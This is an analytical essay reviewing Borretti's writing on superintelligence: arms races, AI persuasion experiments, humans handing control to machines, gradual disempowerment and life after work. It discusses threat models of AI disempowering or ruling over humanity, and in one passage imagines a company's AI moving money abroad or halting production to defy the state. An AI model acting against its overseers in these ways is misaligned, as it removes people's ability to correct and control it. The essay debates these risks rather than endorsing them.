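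Even at the higher risk, a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too, since it then has an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss. This assumes that a second competitor doesn't make disaster more likely. Borretti is right that cooperation can be rational for both sides, but they have to agree on roughly how dangerous the technology is, and each needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

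Borretti blames the belief that superintelligence is inevitable for AI executives wanting to build it first and security officials wanting to beat China. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, had already accused technology leaders of presenting it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who could make it safe. Borretti extends the charge to people who work on AI safety, "many (most?)" of whom, he says, consider superintelligence inevitable and, if it goes right, extremely desirable.

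Borretti names Nate Soares as his example, which is a strange choice. In the sentence Borretti quotes, Soares calls aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the universe's resources into flourishing. Soares wants it eventually, but he co-wrote a book asking governments to stop anyone from building it, so he can't think it inevitable in the near future. The rationalists who agree with Soares already accept the conclusion of *On Inevitability*. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti himself tells readers to support ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international agreement to halt development.

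The essay's objection is stronger against people who join AI companies because they think someone careful should be there. But they don't have to believe that AI development is inevitable either. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a halt has good reason to prepare for the 80 per cent chance that development continues.

Borretti thinks that many rationalists are looking for solutions that don't exist. If AI takes every job, the usual proposal is a universal basic income, which the state pays out of taxes on the AI economy. He asks why a state would keep paying people it doesn't need and who can't strike or rebel. He says talk of laws and institutions is "just shuffling the papers", because people without economic value have no power. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do no paid work and governments are still afraid of them. But they live among workers who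 expect to grow old, and the police and army are still human. Borretti's worry is serious, but his "no solution" is too confident, because no country has yet tried to stay democratic when nobody's labour mattered.

### What could a superintelligence do?

In the same essay, Borretti writes that in a world of vastly superhuman machines "we will be crushed underfoot". By November he was more cautious, arguing in *ASI as a Black Box* that the definition of a superintelligence implies very little about its powers. Human geniuses give only a lower bound. Physics rules out faster-than-light travel at any level of intelligence, but most abilities have no comparable theory, so what a superintelligence could do is an empirical question.

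That also counts against his own prediction. The definition supports his claim that people would lose their economic importance, at least in mental work, but it doesn't imply that the machines would crush them. He could still argue that nobody should build something whose powers are unknown and whose effects may be irreversible.

One of his two main cases is scientific discovery, which depends on intelligence, existing knowledge and access to observations. Nobody knows how much each contributes. He calls intelligence's contribution the "intelligence elasticity" of discovery, meaning the percentage by which discovery speeds up when intelligence rises by 1 per cent. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would make science a thousand times faster if the elasticity is 1, but only about eight times faster if it is 0.3, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Borretti guesses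 that science would accelerate but doesn't say by how much.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny among possible brain designs, since both have the same parts and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. This gives rationalists a general reason to think that human intelligence is probably far from the maximum. But we can't infer from this how much better than humans a mind could be at any particular skill. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child.

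Borretti's other case is persuasion, for which there is now some good evidence. *Import AI 462*, an issue of Clark's AI newsletter, describes four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters.

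The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. The tool could show what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, and it narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI write at human speed and in messages of human length, and its lead of 4.1 percentage points over the coached debaters fell to zero. In the last experiment, the AI beat experienced charity canvassers by 5.9 points on policy. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised about 11p more per person than canvassers who had worked on real campaigns for that charity.

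AI can already out-persuade experts, at least in a text chat, which raises Borretti's lower bound but doesn't settle the upper one. The third experiment suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information faster, and that advantage may run out because readers can only take in so much. The participants had also agreed to take part, and nobody argued the other side. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the lead probably doesn't extend outside the lab, where persuasion also includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies.

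It may be possible to say something about the limits of persuasion without experiments. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests as well as yours and show them the evidence. A superintelligence should be extremely good at finding such deals, so even using only honest persuasion, it would probably be well above human level. Because this method only works when everyone benefits, it can't explain how an AI would talk a country into its own ruin all at once, but it might explain how a minister hands over one decision after another to a better adviser, with the minister gaining a little each time.

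An earlier LessWrong post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, makes the upper limit seem less important. Lenin and Hitler took over countries with human powers of persuasion, so an AI could pick ambitious people, help them all and put more effort into those who make progress. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one in a thousand succeeded. But that figure assumes the attempts are independent, when would-be dictators of the same country would get in each other's way and the exposure of one would put everyone on guard against the rest. One commenter also doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, which it hasn't done for mathematics.

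## His objections to the future that AI builders hope for

Borretti would object to the life a superintelligence gave people even if it treated everyone kindly. He usually pictures that life as the one in the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, with no money and hardly any illness. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. Its humans spend about four centuries on parties, games and travel, and then most choose to die.

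People who build AI do like the Culture novels. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in them, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the series the best picture of a future with human-level AI. Borretti infers from such tastes that the admirers would welcome human disempowerment. This doesn't follow, because a reader can want the Culture's abundance and still dislike its government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ended a 2024 essay by discussing one of the novels, which he praised for its picture of a society where fairness and cooperation win.

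### The Culture and the other road

In *The Other Road*, Borretti calls himself a classical transhumanist. He wants to use technology to change himself so that he can learn, think and do more, rather than have a machine do these things for him. AI interests him only as a stopgap for reaching the other technologies sooner. He is demoralised that more people seem to want to "build a benevolent god to rule over us" than to become godlike themselves. In *Timon, a companion*, Likavcan calls Borretti's fiction explicitly transhuman, with stories about space stations, minds born in virtual worlds and people in printed bodies.

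Yudkowsky had taken the same side long before. In his December 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, he complained that the Minds are the Culture's real main characters and leave its humans little of importance to do. He hoped the first superintelligence would not be a person, so that it wouldn't replace humans as the main characters in their own story. More recently he has argued that governments should halt AI and that people should use the time to make themselves smarter. A popular LessWrong post of December 2023 proposed using gene editing to make adults smarter. So the future Borretti prefers is at least as much a rationalist ideal as the one he attacks.

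In *The Gentle Romance*, a story published by Asimov Press, an AI tells a man worried about ageing and overpopulation that people will one day live in virtual worlds and stop identifying with their bodies. When he asks whether he will become an AI too, it says not quite, because its mind is alien, whereas his future self will still be recognisable. This is close to the "human-descended" future Borretti wants, with an AI as the guide.

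His alternative has two problems. It is slow, because a child with an edited genome takes about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies release new models every few months, so it would need a long halt to AI. It could also divide people. A woman a thousand times cleverer than her neighbours would need their labour no more than a machine would, and they would have to hope that she still saw herself as one of them.

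Borretti blames the appeal of the Culture on ordinary people, who he thinks want to "watch Netflix and die". But nobody has yet offered them the alternative, and their viewing habits when tired after work are poor evidence of what they would do with better brains and no job.

### Handing over control to keep up

Borretti used to assume that people would want to stay in charge of AI, so solving alignment would be enough to keep them in charge. He now expects them to give up control, a thesis that has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the people, companies and states that hand more power to AI outcompete those that don't. In the strong version, people gladly hand over power because the machines will use it better.

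He compares the weak version to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. The scores below are invented, not Borretti's, and show the results for two rival companies, with Company A's score first.

| | B keeps control | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
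| **A hands over** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by handing over control and 3 by keeping it. If B hands over control, A gets 2 by handing it over too and 1 by keeping it. So both hand over control and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

This depends on the AI being good enough to trust. If a company that handed over control alone scored 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because its AI made expensive mistakes, A would do best to keep control as long as B did. Both companies could then stay in charge, but either would hand over control if it expected the other to. Progress on alignment could make the weak thesis more likely to come true, because leaders would risk less by delegating.

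Repetition can also help. If each company would respond to a rival's handover by permanently handing over control itself, then under the scores in the table, keeping control scores better for any company that values a point next year at more than half a point this year. But each company has to be able to tell whether the other has handed over control, which is difficult if a board of human directors still meets every month to approve whatever the AI recommends.

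Borretti applies the argument to war in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. Human leaders have a fraction of the machines' knowledge and need eight hours' sleep, so an AI could organise a counterattack before anyone had woken them. States that take humans out of the decision therefore gain an advantage. Governments have resisted some of this pressure so far. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easy to keep while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but it would be harder to keep if a few seconds decided the outcome.

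Someone might object that democracies, though slow, have tended to beat autocracies. Borretti answers that a democracy of great apes would still lose to an autocracy of humans. His answer works if the machines are vastly more intelligent than we are. If they are only somewhat more intelligent, a state that kept arguing and correcting its mistakes might well beat one that obeyed a single AI system.

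Jan Kulveit and colleagues had already developed the weak thesis further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper they also posted on LessWrong in January 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour, attention and support. As AI replaces people in each of them, that reason disappears, and losses in one spread to the others, even if no AI plots against anyone. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit machines, and a government funded by taxes from machines has less reason to refuse. The paper explains better than Borretti does why protecting one institution, such as elections, might not be enough.

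### Handing it over by choice

The strong thesis is more original and harder to support. Borretti says people will think, correctly, that the machines "can do a better job than us." He admits that this thesis requires some cynicism about how much people value their autonomy, and he describes his evidence as tiny grains that built up over months.

Many of Borretti's examples concern writing. He kept finding AI prose in blog posts, newspapers and the instructions for software projects. He then read a paper against using language models in mathematics and reviewed a book about life after human-level AI, both of which he says were written by a language model. A college professor defended using AI to write papers. People who do this say that the ideas are theirs and the machine only does the wording. Borretti thinks they have handed over most of the thinking, because people find out what they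 think by writing it down, and he sees no higher-level work for them to move on to.

He has similar complaints about programmers. He says they used to discuss compilers and logic, but since the arrival of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they talk about prompts and "agentic harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. They learn less, even though they produce more. Outside work, he writes, people consult a chatbot before any big decision, and instead of arguing online they post screenshots of ChatGPT refuting their opponents. He asks how much more people will defer to machines in 2040 if they already treat today's flawed ones as oracles.

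Weak pieces of evidence can add up, but Borretti's observations do so slowly. Suppose this much AI writing is 95 per cent likely if people will one day surrender control to AI, and 80 per cent likely if they will hand over only chores. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise an even chance to 54 per cent. Ten independent observations of that strength would raise it to about 85 per cent. Borretti's aren't independent, because AI's low price and convenience explain nearly all of them. He is also most likely to notice AI prose when it is bad, and he can't check most of his guesses about which prose is AI-written.

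There is some better evidence, from people who could overrule a machine, had good reason to, and didn't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a monitoring task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse than participants without the aid. They missed events it hadn't pointed out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. The machine ended up in charge, though this looks more like the result of inattention than of a considered judgement that it should be.

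The software example supports a slightly different worry. Programmers who let AI write their code may not want to give up control, but if they never learn to program, they won't be able to check what the AI does. Control would then pass to the machines because nobody could take it back.

Borretti also says that life in the care of benevolent machines is a popular ideal among people building AI. His example is Dean Ball, hired by OpenAI to work on policy, who has spoken of a "final flowering of humanity" before machines become the main actors. The example is poor because Ball was describing something that "a lot of people would say", and he said he didn't necessarily believe it himself.

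He got better evidence in November 2026, when Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

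Amodei's distinction is a fair objection to Borretti, whose examples are nearly all tasks. But delegating enough tasks can amount to handing over government. A finance minister who lets an AI forecast revenue, draft the budget and rank the options still makes the final choice, but she chooses from a list the AI wrote, for reasons the AI supplied. The dispute also shows that a chief executive still has to deny wanting machines to rule, and the strong thesis looks worse because one could not campaign on it.

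Another question about the strong thesis is what would be wrong with surrender if the machines governed better. Borretti answers that they could exterminate us at any time and we couldn't resist. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a similar idea of freedom, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. This won't persuade someone who cares only about how well people's lives go, but even she should want a way to correct the machines in case they turned out to be worse than they seemed.

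### Why shares won't save anyone

In Silicon Valley, the fear of losing power often takes a more selfish form. People there worry that once AI can do all office work, nobody will be able to move up in society, so anyone who isn't rich by then will join a permanent underclass. Borretti replies that getting rich won't help. He starts from a premise he says he can't prove, that AI will do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply.

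Borretti imagines that companies seeking higher profits first replace their workers with machines. By 2036 or sooner, a few human executives oversee a huge machine workforce, and the state taxes the machine economy to support everyone else. The owners lose their companies next. Their shares are worth something only while the state enforces their claim to the profits, and they have nothing left to offer the state once machines manage the companies and fight the wars. In a serious war, the government demands their factories. When the owners sue, it arrests them and takes everything. The AI running the missile company keeps working under a new board of generals and politicians. Competition between states then removes the humans in government too.

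Governments that respect property usually do better because, as Borretti explains, people work and invest less if they expect the state to take the results. An aligned AI would not react this way. He compares it to bees, which keep making honey after the beekeeper takes some.

Borretti's argument is weakest on the question of whom the AI obeys. An AI trained to be loyal to the shareholders might move the money abroad or stop the production lines when the generals arrived. Borretti says no state would let companies own autonomous weapons, just as none lets them own fighter jets, but a government would have to enforce that rule before the companies became too strong to control. Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, also expects that a state that doesn't need workers would ignore them, but thinks it would answer only to the oligarchs. Borretti admits that one post probably won't persuade readers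 that the rich have so little political power. Which of them is right may depend on who writes the AIs' instructions in the next few years.

He concedes that people might keep some jobs through comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising. For example, an AI might be able to write 100 reports or make 50 lunches in an hour, while a person can write one report or make two lunches. If AI is scarce and an hour of it earns £100 writing reports, each lunch it makes instead costs £2 in lost income, and the person can earn £4 an hour making lunches. If anyone can rent an AI for £1 an hour, a lunch costs 2p and she earns 4p an hour. She would still have work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she could live on it.

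Scott Alexander has written two posts about the same fear on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, but neither mentions Borretti. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay from the blog No Set Gauge. The essay argues that once everyone has equally good AI investment advice, every fortune will grow at the same rate, so whoever is rich at the start will stay rich forever. Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, some of them close to science fiction. For instance, the world's billionaires might move to their own planets, since there are only about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars.

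Borretti finds it "pretty likely" that voters will tax the fortunes away. They would only have to keep the after-tax return on wealth below the economy's growth rate. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year and a fortune by 20 per cent, a family that owned 1 per cent of everything would own about 0.45 per cent ten years later.

This assumes that votes still count. Alexander thinks they will if the government controls powerful AIs itself, or if no group of companies is strong enough to overthrow it. He wonders whether anyone is asking the government to check if the companies' written rules require an AI to side with the company or with the state when the two conflict. That is the right thing to check, but it addresses only half of Borretti's worry, because an AI that obeys the government protects voters only if the government is still accountable to them.

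Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He writes that only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" lies between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty. He argues that you would be fine even there, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, and at worst you would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He tells ambitious people to stop worrying about money and do something that future historians will remember.

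Much of this is a joke, and Alexander doesn't say how he calculated the shoreline. But Borretti also thinks rule by a few owners is unlikely to last. They disagree about the continent, because Alexander treats plenty as a happy ending, while Borretti thinks people living on the machines' generosity would be pets. The moon would also be safe only while the machines, or whoever commanded them, respected Amodei's ownership of the galaxy.

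Borretti doubts that superintelligent machines would keep serving us. He thinks one would find our company dull and come to see its duties to us as a compulsion that needed curing. The rationalists disagree, and they have the better argument. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, a machine that really cared about people would have no reason to want to stop, however intelligent it became. Evolution made parents love their children, and parents who learn this don't usually want to stop loving them. Borretti's objection is stronger against a machine that follows rules it doesn't care about.

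### Company

In September 2026, Borretti said he had never worried about finding meaning without work. While unemployed the year before, he had read books, written code and seen his friends, and he could imagine doing that indefinitely. Seven weeks later, in *We Won't "Just Hang Out"*, he argued that an endless holiday requires other people who exist, who want your company and whose company you want, and that an AI utopia undermines all three conditions. He had already written in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* that people seem to prefer "solipsistic convenience" to human relationships. If so, they may also prefer a machine that is never busy or bored with them.

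*No Man Is an Island* makes a similar case about intellectual work. When Borretti saw that AI would take over programming, he planned to manage agents in his job and go on designing languages and writing essays at home. He now thinks the work at home depends on a community of people who read, argue and build things, and that AI dissolves such communities.

Chess is a counterexample, because people still play each other in enormous numbers even though computers have beaten the best humans since the 1990s. But chess never depended on outside demand for the moves, whereas much of the conversation about compilers came from people who needed compilers. Hobbies that people pursue for competition or companionship should survive better than those that grew up around paid work.

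Communities can also restrict AI writing. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators told users not to submit unedited or lightly edited AI text. The rule can't make anyone want to write, but it gives people who do a better chance of finding human readers.
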